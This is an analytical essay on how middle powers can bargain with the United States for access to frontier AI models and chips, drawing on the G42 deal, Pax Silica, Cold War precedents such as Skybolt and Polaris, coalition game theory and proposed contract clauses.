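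In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a security assurance agreement, which they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration if G42 broke its commitments. The US government therefore had a company with money at stake monitoring G42's compliance.

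The chips took longer. In May 2025 the two governments announced the framework for the Abu Dhabi campus. Reuters reported that it could allow imports of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The UAE agreed to tighten protections against diversion of the chips and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

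The US government released the chips in stages. In September 2025 it licensed Microsoft to ship the Emirates chips with the computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In October it approved further sales, tied to matching Emirati investment in the United States, but none for G42. In November it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for G42, with security and reporting conditions. That was about a third of the yearly share in the Reuters report. These licences set maximum amounts, so they do not show how many chips had arrived by late 2026.

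G42 waited almost two years between announcing the removal of Chinese hardware and getting its own large licence. Removing the hardware was not enough by itself. Chatham House credits the UAE's capital, energy and geopolitical position, and describes the country as a valued partner that still depends on American technology. Critics also noted that an Emirati state-backed fund had used a digital currency from a Trump family company for a $2 billion investment, announced two weeks before the May agreement. The White House denied any connection. A poorer country that removed its Huawei equipment would be unlikely to get as much in return.

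The deal also secured access to chips better than access to models. The Emirati government had given up Chinese hardware and promised heavy investment, but the June 2026 order on Fable 5 still applied to Emirati customers along with all other foreigners. Soon afterwards Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in setting such controls, so that the controls are not "something that gets imposed" on them.

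### Who has AI restraint to sell

Most countries cannot gain access by promising not to build a frontier model, because nobody expects them to build one. Suppose American officials see a 5 per cent chance that a middle power will build one outside their control, which would do the United States 100 units of harm. A completely reliable promise not to build it would be worth 5 units. If refusing to export chips would cut the chance to 1 per cent but lose 2 units in sales, the total expected loss would be 3 units, so the officials should give up no more than 3 units for the promise.

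Giving up a rival's technology can be worth more. If the same country has a 60 per cent chance of buying a Chinese cloud system, and the United States would lose 20 from the purchase, a promise not to buy it is worth 12. G42 had something similar to offer. It was already using Chinese equipment, so American officials could already see what it would do without a deal.

A state can also promise to keep Chinese companies out of its data centres, to protect model weights from theft, or to forbid the use of a model's outputs to train a competitor. Even a state with no AI laboratory can offer this, if it hosts enough chips or customers for the promises to matter. Many of these promises also serve the state's own security, so it gives up less by making them. But the United States can demand some of them as a condition of sale, as it did over Chinese data-centre customers in November 2026, and the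 state then gets only the right to keep buying in return.

The few countries with serious developers are in a stronger bargaining position. France could in principle offer to limit which future models Mistral publishes, and South Korea could do the same for its national programme. Neither has a frontier model, and both rely on Nvidia, so Washington could obstruct their progress as it obstructed Park's reprocessing plant. Their latency is probably near the lower end of Volpe's range.

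A country's promise to stop developing a dangerous model is easiest to believe before the training run, when the supplier can still monitor the chips. Once the model is trained, the country can delete the weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and it still has the engineers who know how to train another.

### Checking whether a partner keeps its promise

Removing hardware is the easiest promise to check, because inspectors can count servers. Selling shares is also easy to check, because company records show whether an investor has sold. Limits on use are much harder to check. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can examine a customer's requests, although the customer may hide what they are for. If the customer has downloaded the model, nobody can easily monitor how it is used.

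Large training runs fall somewhere in between. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that their size makes them visible. He projects that a frontier run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and 5 gigawatts of power, which is also the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus. He also notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

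Belfield suggests that the largest data centres give auditors anonymised reports of how they use their chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was doing. Inspectors would then visit to compare the reports with the hardware and look for tampering.

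These checks work only on chips the auditors know about. A government could keep a hidden stock, or spread one run across many small sites. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for huge data centres.

A partner should also ask who will see the results. An American cloud company that runs a foreign data centre can report on its use more easily than a foreign inspector can, but this may reveal the host country's business to the US government. The partner will want a neutral auditor and some way to prove that it has complied, because its assurances alone may not be believed, as when Kissinger didn't believe Taiwan's repeated assurances.

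### Proposals for an AI non-proliferation treaty

Belfield's larger plan would make access to the most advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. Each country would first regulate its own frontier developers, with risk assessments before training, security standards, data-centre audits and independent testing before release. An international AI agency would help spread the benefits of AI and certify that national rules met a common standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips.

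This requires less restraint than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. A certified country could still train a frontier model under supervision, but it would give up secret or unsafe training. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

Cullen O'Keefe made a related proposal, called "Chips for Peace", in Lawfare in 2024. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with members, and keep the necessary hardware from states that might undercut them. The name recalls Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, which offered countries civil nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use.

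Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency is a poor model for regulating AI. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium by weight, but software has no equivalent. Belfield would reply that inspectors could count chips instead. That answer is reasonable for the largest training runs but weaker for models already trained and copied.

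Fairness is another problem. West German opponents of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called it a superpower diktat because it let a few states keep what it denied to everyone else. An AI treaty that left the leading models under American and Chinese control would meet the same complaint, unless other members had a firm claim to use them. Belfield proposes chips as the incentive, but certification would remove only one reason to refuse a sale, so a member that passed every inspection could still have to wait behind other buyers.

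The offer may also lose value if China sells good enough chips without conditions, because fewer countries will then accept inspections to buy American ones. The plan therefore works best while American suppliers are hard to replace, but that is also when the United States has the least need to promise anything in return. Dependent partners would do well to ask for quantities and delivery dates before they accept inspections.

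### Signs of a bad exchange

Several warning signs recur in these cases.

- The concession is permanent and the reward is not. A supplier can withdraw access in days, as Woodward and Rogoyski warn, but a country that has dismissed its engineers cannot get them back as quickly.
- The partner delivers everything first. G42 could have asked for some chips at each stage of its break with China.
- The promise removes the fallback, as in the example of the health ministry that closed its open-weight programme.
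- The terms have no clear limit. A promise to avoid "Chinese technology" could grow from servers to investors, then to researchers and open-weight models, with the supplier deciding each time what counts.
- The promise comes only from a developer, whose government can overrule it.
- Other countries get the same access for less. The Emirati nuclear agreement has a partial remedy for this, and an AI agreement could have a wider one that covers every customer of the same supplier.
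- The supplier could take the restraint for nothing. If a programme would stop as soon as Washington refused a chip licence, the partner should sell its promise early, while American officials still think the programme might succeed.

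## Bargaining alone or in a group

Countries that depend on the same supplier can negotiate separately or agree on joint terms. A group can offer a bigger market and combine assets held by different members, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory. The supplier also finds it harder to punish several partners at once. But it can try to break up the group by offering one member a private deal.

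### Why members leave a group

Suppose one state makes chipmaking equipment and another makes memory chips, and both want guaranteed access to American frontier models. Each can hold out for joint terms or accept a private offer. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with the equipment-making state's gain first.

| | Memory state holds out | Memory state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Equipment state holds out** | 70, 70 | 30, 80 |
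| **Equipment state accepts** | 80, 30 | 50, 50 |

The equipment state does better by accepting, whatever the memory state does. It gets 80 instead of 70 if the memory state holds out, and 50 instead of 30 if the memory state accepts. The memory state faces the same payoffs, so both accept and get 50 each, although each would get 70 if both held out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

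The supplier has good reason to be generous to the first state that leaves the group. If all these gains come at the supplier's expense, it gives up 140 under joint terms but only 110 if it buys off one state and gives the other little.

The two states could each put down a deposit of 15, which a state would lose if it accepted a private offer. A state that left first would then get 65, which is less than the 70 it would get if both held out. But a state that expected its partner to leave would still leave too, because it would get 35 by leaving and only 30 by holding out. Only a deposit above 20 would make holding out the better choice whether or not the partner left.

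An agreement to share the gains could work without a deposit. If one state took the private offer, each would get 55 from their combined 110, so leaving first would no longer benefit either state. A state whose partner had already left would get 55 by holding out and 50 by leaving too. The supplier can block this by forbidding the first state to share its access, much as the Quebec Agreement barred Britain from sharing atomic information with third parties without American consent.

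Cooperation is also easier if the states expect to negotiate together again. Suppose a state gains 10 by abandoning its partner now, but loses 20 in every later negotiation because the partner never trusts it again. Staying with the partner is then worthwhile if, after each negotiation, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. But a government that thinks access to the next few models will settle its security for decades may not care about later negotiations.

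### The 1982 gas pipeline dispute

In 1982, four European governments stayed united against an American order that, like the June 2026 directive, applied to foreigners. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks lent money for it, and European companies supplied turbines and compressors, many based on designs from the American company General Electric.

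After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying the pipeline. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences. The ban covered contracts these companies had already signed.

Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies in carrying out the contracts. The French government ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally in Europe, used a 1980 law to forbid British companies to obey the American ban. West Germany and Italy told their companies that they expected them to deliver.

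The Commerce Department barred the companies that shipped equipment from buying American goods, then narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment. On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced that the allies had agreed to study their dependence on Soviet energy, sign no new Soviet gas contracts during the study and tighten controls on strategic exports. France said it was not a party to any such agreement. The pipeline was delivering gas to Western Europe by 1984.

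Reagan gave way partly because European defiance had made the sanctions largely pointless, as the equipment was reaching the Soviet Union anyway. American manufacturers such as Caterpillar were also losing sales and lobbied against the sanctions, and George Shultz, who became secretary of state that July, wanted to end the quarrel.

The group held together for several reasons. All four countries had jobs and signed contracts to protect during a recession, and the order affected them at the same time. Washington did not divide them by exempting one. The equipment was in European factories, so each government could defy the order by letting its companies deliver. French and British law also protected companies that might otherwise have obeyed the Americans. The penalties fell on a handful of companies, so the governments could bear them.

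The location of the equipment matters most for the comparison with AI. France could order a factory in Le Havre to ship a compressor, but it couldn't order an American company to keep running a model on its servers for French hospitals. To put pressure on Washington over a model, the allies would have to withhold something else, which would hurt some of them more than others. If the Netherlands refused to export lithography machines, it would suffer far more than Italy would.

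### How the allies responded in June 2026

The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also affected every ally at once, but the allies did not respond with a joint refusal. Three days later, President Macron of France hosted G7 leaders at Evian. According to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the leaders discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Several delegations raised the idea with Commerce Secretary Lutnick around the opening dinner. One diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies, so this was still undecided.

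Such a scheme would have helped its members, but it might also have weakened any wider coalition. In 1982 nobody had a private exemption to protect. A list of trusted partners would give each country on it a reason to stay quiet when Washington cut off countries outside it.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Washington lifted the controls. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* described allies frustrated over access to Mythos, but an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who formerly led NATO's work on cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects where they lack consensus. She expected them to talk informally on the sidelines instead.

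Britain and the European Commission each pursued access on their own.

| Who sought access | How | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Talks with Washington and the developers | Early tests of Mythos, a delay for Mythos 5.1 in September, renewed testing in October |
| European Commission | Its own requests | An OpenAI cybersecurity model, but still no Mythos in early July |
| Other G7 members | For some, talks with Lutnick at Evian | Fable 5 on 1 July, like every other customer |

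The return of Fable 5 doesn't show that allied pressure worked. Anthropic was holding daily talks with the Commerce Department, and customers in countries that had never complained got the model back on the same day. The episode also doesn't show that a coalition would have failed, because the allies never tried one. Nineteen days would have been very little time to agree on joint terms and a joint penalty.

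### What Pax Silica promises its members

The United States, as the supplier, convenes the largest existing group of its own partners, Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA (2026). The June 2026 membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes Britain, India and the Emirates, but not France, Italy or Canada.

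The EU joined the US alliance on AI supplies, and several member countries, including the Netherlands and Finland, also joined under their own names. The EU, Germany and Greece signed in Washington on 23 June, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), while the order on Fable 5 was still in force. France had at first opposed EU membership, according to Brookings.

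The State Department has drafted a letter threatening to exclude countries from Pax Silica if they also join China's rival organisation, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. If Washington also applied this rule to a coalition of allied customers, each member would have to give up Pax Silica's investment projects to join, and Washington could easily strike a private deal with one of them by offering to readmit it.

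Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* does not give a country a right to any AI model. The declaration encourages partnerships on "frontier foundation models" and says its signatories "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. It does not define a trusted partner, names no models, quantities or dates, and provides no remedy for a member that is refused access. The founding members had signed it six months before the June order, but Washington still cut off their citizens along with everyone else.

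On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it in full. The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the main provisions cover only protection, describing the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories should safeguard together.

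The declaration's description of sensitive technologies includes software "whose unauthorized transfer or misuse could pose significant risks" to the signatories' security. That fits a model skilled at cyberattacks. A US official could therefore cite the declaration to justify withholding Mythos more easily than an ally could cite it to argue for access.

The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, investment hubs and security. Delegates discussed what the groups could produce within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). None of the groups is devoted to access, though members could raise it in the ones on adoption or security.

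No EU government signed that day. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported objections to the draft's vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and possible limits on Europe's freedom to regulate. A footnote in the final text may be a small concession: it says that some participants take "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign a week later.

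### The case for close alignment

In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House sort middle powers' options into four types. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge.

Alignment is the quickest option, because only two governments have to agree. It can also win things that no large group could get. Washington might let one trusted institute test a dangerous model before release, but it would hesitate to let twenty countries do so, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. When Congress allowed the sharing of nuclear weapon designs in 1958, it set a standard that only Britain met. If Britain had insisted that every NATO ally receive the same designs, it would probably have received none.

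In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, British Progress wants Britain's continued access to serve the commercial and strategic interests of both Washington and the laboratories, while Britain prepares to cope if it loses that access. On this view, a dependent country should make itself useful and bargain alone, because joining a group would dilute its leverage.

Britain's close relationship with the United States did not protect the specific access it cared about in September 2026, which was its testers' access to new AI models. On 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from British testers. The request broke no promise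 in the partnership, which concerned defence and infrastructure.

An article in Just Security makes a related complaint about Britain's earlier technology deal with the United States. It says the deal could help sustain access to American laboratories, but calls it an "unnecessary and premature capitulation" by a country in a relatively strong position.

### The case for a bloc within US-led arrangements

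A government that wants American supply can still bargain for it as part of a group. Brookings recommends that middle powers work within Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's, such as protecting supply chains from Chinese pressure, and alongside it where they need their own capacity. A bloc that did this would keep the benefits of Pax Silica membership and give Washington less reason to retaliate.

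A bloc could also argue, with good reason, that reliable access serves American goals. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg said that the United States must ensure that American-led systems are "the global default", and customers are more likely to adopt systems they can count on. A bloc could ask for a notice period before any cut-off, consultation on new controls, and a published definition of a trusted partner. The United States would give up little by granting these requests, and it could grant them to everyone without handing over a dangerous model.

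In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but acknowledges that its critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. A bloc inside it would still depend on Washington to call meetings and decide whose signature to seek next. European governments could delay together in November, but Washington held the signing without them and expected to collect their signatures separately.

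### The case for an independent coalition

The strongest argument for acting outside Washington's arrangements is that, as guywj points out, nobody has seriously tried it. The assets already exist, so the coalition could start without Leicht's $500 billion. Winning access would save that money, and if the coalition held together but failed to win access, its members could use the same organisation to build a shared model.

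guywj treats an early collapse as a cheap test run. That seems too optimistic. A failed threat could leave its members with new tariffs and a supplier looking for other sources, and the first state to leave might keep its private deal long after the others had lost their bargaining power.

Researchers at the University of Oxford propose that countries start with joint development instead of joint threats. They suggest that Britain work with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in a consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Shared facilities could hold a group together between crises, because a member that left would lose access to them.

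European companies have made a small start. On 3 December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced investment pledges by eight companies, including ASML and Mistral, which will develop computing capacity together. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that 80 companies put forward projects worth more than €3 billion in total. That sum is less than one per cent of Leicht's estimate for a frontier model, and the companies did not promise to take a common position towards Washington.

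Middle powers have also begun to take joint positions on AI safety. By October 2026 Norway and Finland had led 20 countries and the EU in a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but Britain did not. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as only a call to action, but possibly a sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate. The article urges Britain to lead that coordination and specialise in AI security.

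Britain would bring testing skill that the others want. It also has more to lose than Norway if Washington takes offence, because its testers already get models early. Burnham plans to seek a "pact" on AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report, he will need both the United States and China to agree. The pact might make models safer, but customers could hardly use it to bargain with a supplier that has to agree to it.

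### Choosing for each demand

A government can use different strategies for different goals. It can seek early testing or a particular model bilaterally, since Washington is unlikely to grant these to a large group. It can ask for notice and consultation through a bloc, because Washington can grant one rule for everyone more easily than twenty exceptions. An independent coalition makes most sense as protection against a long exclusion, which would hurt its members badly enough to justify the losses from withholding supplies.

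Such a coalition should probably be small. If each member has a 90 per cent chance of staying, and the group fails when anyone leaves, a group of three has a 73 per cent chance of surviving and a group of ten has a 35 per cent chance. A larger group can survive if the members that leave supply nothing essential, so the most important members to keep are the few states that make the machines, memory and materials.

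A partner can make a bilateral deal without undermining the group if it takes the other members into account. It can refuse any term that forbids cooperation with them and ask that they be able to join on the same terms. Washington may not accept either condition, but its response would at least show whether it was offering the deal in return for the partner's cooperation or for its departure from the group.

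### Commitments that make defection costly

A government can abandon a joint statement without penalty. Brookings proposes binding, reciprocal public procurement, in which members commit to buying from one another's companies. A Korean robot maker with long-term orders from European hospitals would then lobby Seoul to stay in the group. The contracts would need to let buyers cancel if the seller's government left the group. Otherwise, that government could accept Washington's offer while its companies kept their orders.

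A coalition can also take the decision away from its individual members. EU countries cannot sign their own tariff deals with Washington, because trade policy belongs to the union. But the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so American officials can still put pressure on The Hague alone. A coalition could agree in advance which exports to slow, for how long, and under what conditions, such as when any member's access is cut off for more than 30 days. Each member would need its export licensing law in place before a dispute, and might also want a law like the one Britain passed in 1980 to protect companies that refuse a foreign order.

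The group must also support the member that the United States punishes first. If the United States put tariffs on Dutch goods alone, the other members could share the loss through a common fund. In the invented example, a payment of 25 from the fund would raise a state's payoff from holding out alone from 30 to 55, which is more than the 50 it would get by accepting along with its partner. The payment would not stop a state from leaving first, so the group would still need a deposit or something similar.

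### Signs that a coalition is failing

A bargaining group usually starts to weaken before any member announces that it is leaving. Members stop telling each other what Washington has offered, or they describe separate talks as a useful addition to the joint ones. Ministers keep issuing statements but postpone the licensing law or the payment into the common fund. Members drop a subject from the formal agenda because they cannot agree on it, as Tiirmaa-Klaar described at NATO.

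Companies can also reveal a split in the group. If ASML or Samsung asks for an exemption from a joint restriction and its government supports the request, American officials will know which government to approach with their next offer. The group should worry even more if Washington exempts one member from a penalty and the others can't find out what that member gave in return. The remaining members should then check whether they still have enough to bargain with, because the next private offer will probably be worse than the first.

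## Writing terms that survive a change of mind

A supplier may change its mind because a product fails, its plans shift or a new government takes office. The partner can seldom prevent this, but the terms it signed will affect what it gets afterwards. Britain learned this from Skybolt, an American missile that was supposed to keep British bombers useful into the 1970s.

### The missile Britain never received

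By early 1960 Britain had spent about £60 million on Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted to drop it if he could get a replacement. That March, President Eisenhower offered to sell him Skybolt, a missile that bombers could launch from far outside enemy air defences (*Memorandum From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*). The offer was "subject only to US priorities" and depended on the Americans finishing the missile successfully and on time. In a separate paragraph, Eisenhower welcomed Britain's willingness to let American submarine depot ships use Scottish ports.

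Britain cancelled Blue Streak, and the first American depot ship reached Holy Loch in Scotland in March 1961. By late 1962 Skybolt was behind schedule, over budget and failing its tests, and the United States had other missiles that could do the same job, so President Kennedy decided to cancel it.

Kennedy initially offered Britain little in return. According to the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962), he was not eager to pay much towards a weapon that only Britain would use. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, planned to let Britain finish Skybolt at its own expense, buy the Hound Dog missile instead, or join a nuclear force shared with other allies. McNamara also suggested that Britain might get a newer weapon, such as the submarine-launched Polaris, if it agreed to put that weapon in a shared force.

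Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas on 19 December. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), Macmillan said that he relied on a "gentlemen's understanding", not on the terms of the Skybolt agreement, and that Eisenhower had asked for the submarine base in return. The terms would not have helped Macmillan, because both of Eisenhower's conditions let the United States withdraw.

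Kennedy now offered to pay half of the $200 million needed to finish Skybolt. But McNamara admitted that only 20 to 30 per cent of the missiles might work, and the Americans' doubts were already public, which made Skybolt hard to defend in Parliament. Macmillan turned down the offer and asked for Polaris. Kennedy worried about how France and Germany would react. Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, replied that a rift between Britain and the United States would damage NATO far more than a row with France.

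In the *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, the United States agreed to provide Polaris missiles "on a continuing basis". Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign them to NATO, except when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

That exception let Macmillan say that Britain still had its own deterrent. It was valuable because Britain had won the right at Nassau to decide when its own interests were supreme, whereas in 1960 Washington alone had decided what counted as "US priorities". Britain had also made a vague promise in return for a specific one. Both governments promised only their "best endeavors" towards the shared NATO force, which Washington later abandoned while it kept supplying the missiles.

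### What the Polaris agreement secured

The UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963) tied British supply to American supply by providing Britain's missiles from the same production lines as the US Navy's, with the same contract terms and quality checks. Britain paid the normal price plus 5 per cent towards research and development, far less than developing its own missile would have cost.

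Each country had to share later improvements with the other. Britain also received the technical documents it needed to maintain the missiles and make repair parts. Officials from each side worked in the other's project office, a joint group met about every three months, and Britain could audit the accounts every year. In return, Britain had to protect the technology about as well as the Americans did and could not share it without their consent. The agreement has no article on termination.

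In 1982 the two governments extended the agreement to a new missile, Trident II, without having to renegotiate the whole agreement. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1983), every reference to Polaris would also mean Trident II, and Britain would contribute $116 million to development.

Britain can launch its missiles without American permission but depends on the United States to maintain them. The missiles return there for maintenance every few years, and Britain also buys the shells that enclose its warheads from the United States, according to Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025). BASIC's *UK’s nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* cites a Guardian article's claim that the force would last "months at best" without American help. That seems too pessimistic, since the missiles go years between maintenance visits, though the force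 would eventually decline.

In 1987 British ministers asked how easily the United States could end its nuclear obligations. They were told that the terms were as good as Britain could expect, but that the United States might still end the 1958 nuclear agreement if it thought its interests were suffering (NonPro Archive, *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987*, 2024). The United States had already cut the exchange of information back to basic matters when Britain stopped testing weapons in the 1960s. A supplier can therefore provide much less under an agreement without ending it.

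Britain's Polaris agreement with the United States has lasted partly because the US Navy needed the same missiles, whereas Skybolt failed because the US Air Force could manage without it. An AI customer that signs up for one named model is in a weak position, like Britain's with Skybolt, because developers often replace their models within a year.

### Control of the F-35, and Turkey's removal

Britain contributed about $2 billion to developing the F-35 fighter, more than any other foreign partner. It wanted to maintain and upgrade its aircraft without asking Washington each time. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology this required. In May President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft in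 a way that preserved its "operational sovereignty". Britain signed up to the next stage of the programme that December.

Three years later an American official told Reuters that no partner would get the F-35's source code. Britain instead uses a laboratory it shares with Australia, on an American air base in Florida, to update the data its aircraft use to recognise threats. It can decide where its F-35s fly, but it needs the United States for new software and for access to the base.

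The term "operational sovereignty" was too vague to settle those questions. An AI agreement should instead list what the partner can do without permission, such as connecting the model to new data, changing its instructions, moving it to another data centre and running it offline for 90 days. Engineers can then test each item before the partner pays.

A supplier can expel a partner, as the United States did when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. Turkey had joined in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft and made more than 900 of their parts. It also bought Russia's S-400 air defence system. American officials feared Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35, and warned Turkey that it would have to choose between the two. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and the White House announced Turkey's removal five days later.

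Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion, and for years it got neither aircraft nor a refund. The manufacturer had formally handed Turkey its first F-35 in June 2018, but the aircraft was still in the United States, where Turkish pilots were training. Legal ownership gave Turkey little protection because the Americans had physical control.

The American concern was reasonable, and Turkey had plenty of warning. But a partner that accepts limits on using a rival's technology can still ask for a list of the banned products, time to remove them, and a refund if the supplier ends the deal. Physical possession matters for AI too, because a supplier cannot easily take back a model that the partner already holds.

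### The American exits from AUKUS

Under AUKUS, a defence partnership with the United States and Britain, Australia plans to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. The agreement that lets the three countries share naval nuclear propulsion technology took effect in January 2025, and any of them can leave it with a year's notice.

In December 2023, Congress added a further condition that the president must certify, at least 270 days before a transfer, that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities. American shipyards were then building about 1.2 attack submarines a year, and the navy said they needed to build about 2.3 to supply both countries. A future president could therefore refuse to transfer the submarines without breaking the law or the agreement.

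Australia has promised $3 billion to expand the shipyards and began paying in 2025, with no published right to a refund. The payments make sense because slow production is the most likely reason for a refusal. But Australia could have protected itself better by linking each payment to the number of submarines the yards completed.

AI developers also have limited compute, and they would like to promise access only when they have enough of it. A customer should ask that any shortage reduce its service by the same percentage as it reduces service to comparable American customers. The developer could then still ration compute during a shortage, but it could not make foreign customers bear the whole reduction.

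### Clauses for an AI agreement

| Clause | What it protects against | How the supplier could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exclusion from later models | Releasing the best model only by invitation |
| Equal treatment | Higher prices, later releases or worse versions for foreigners | Slowing the service in ways customers cannot easily see |
| Notice | Overnight loss of service | Declaring an emergency |
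| Service during disputes | Pressure to accept a bad settlement | Obeying a government order to stop |
| Locally run model | Remote shutdown | Refusing the export licence or requiring regular online checks |
| Security duties | A cut-off after a theft or leak | Raising the standard until the partner fails |
| Updates | A local model that becomes outdated | Sending updates late or removing useful abilities |
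| Audit | Hidden limits on speed or quality | Calling the relevant records secret |
| Compensation | The cost of switching | Blaming a government order |
| Renewal | Losing everything on the expiry date | Delaying talks until the partner is desperate |

The partner can close some of these loopholes with more precise wording. For scope, it can ask for the best model the developer sells to any American company, and for any model that replaces it. For security, it can accept the developer's own standard as of the day of signing and require both sides' consent for any later change.

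Hidden limits on service are harder to detect. Leicht compares AI suppliers to oil exporters, which can always claim that some constraint outside the contract forced them to cut supply. An auditor could send the same test tasks from both countries every week and compare the speed and quality of the answers. A large, persistent gap would be good evidence of unequal treatment, whatever explanation the supplier gave.

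Washington is unlikely to sign a notice clause without an emergency exception, so the partner should try to limit how long an emergency can last and to require written reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments also seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Some developers may support such limits. Rozenshtein writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued days before the June 2026 order that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

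A locally run model gives the best protection against a sudden shutdown, but it is the hardest to get. The developer would have to send the model's weights abroad, and export law covers that more clearly than it covers remote use. The partner could ask for a slightly older model, which would do less damage if it leaked, on hardware that resists copying. The model must run without contacting the developer, because one that needs a daily online check can still stop overnight.

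### Why a company's promise is not enough

A developer's promise not to cut off a customer can cover the developer's own decisions but not orders from its government, because managers who disobeyed could face fines or prison. Contracts usually excuse a company from performing when the law forbids it. Even a contract that provided for compensation would not restore the customer's access to the model.

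An export licence is less secure than it seems because American regulations let the Commerce Department revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. A partner that negotiates only with the developer therefore gets no promise from the department that can stop supply.

A promise between governments binds the government that can order restrictions. Before restricting a model, the Commerce Department would have to consider the agreement and would probably hear from American diplomats who wanted to keep it. If Washington broke the promise, the partner could lawfully suspend some of its own promises, and other allies would have reason to doubt their own agreements.

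A government can change its mind. A US president can withdraw from many international agreements, and Congress can pass a law that overrides an earlier treaty within the United States. The partner therefore needs both the government's promise to permit the service and the developer's promise to provide it.

The legal form may matter less than the working relationship. The Polaris agreement took effect on signature, without a Senate vote, and has lasted more than sixty years. An AI agreement could copy its joint offices and regular meetings, so that officials who know both systems hear about a problem before anyone drafts an order.

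### Making breach costly

The simplest protection is to deliver in stages. Suppose a partner agrees to give the supplier chipmaking materials worth 60 for a year of access. If it sends everything in January, the supplier can stop the service in February and keep all the materials. If the partner sends 5 a month and stops when the service stops, it can lose at most about 5. The final month is still a risk because the supplier then has no further deliveries to lose. The two sides should therefore agree on the next year's exchange before the current one ends.

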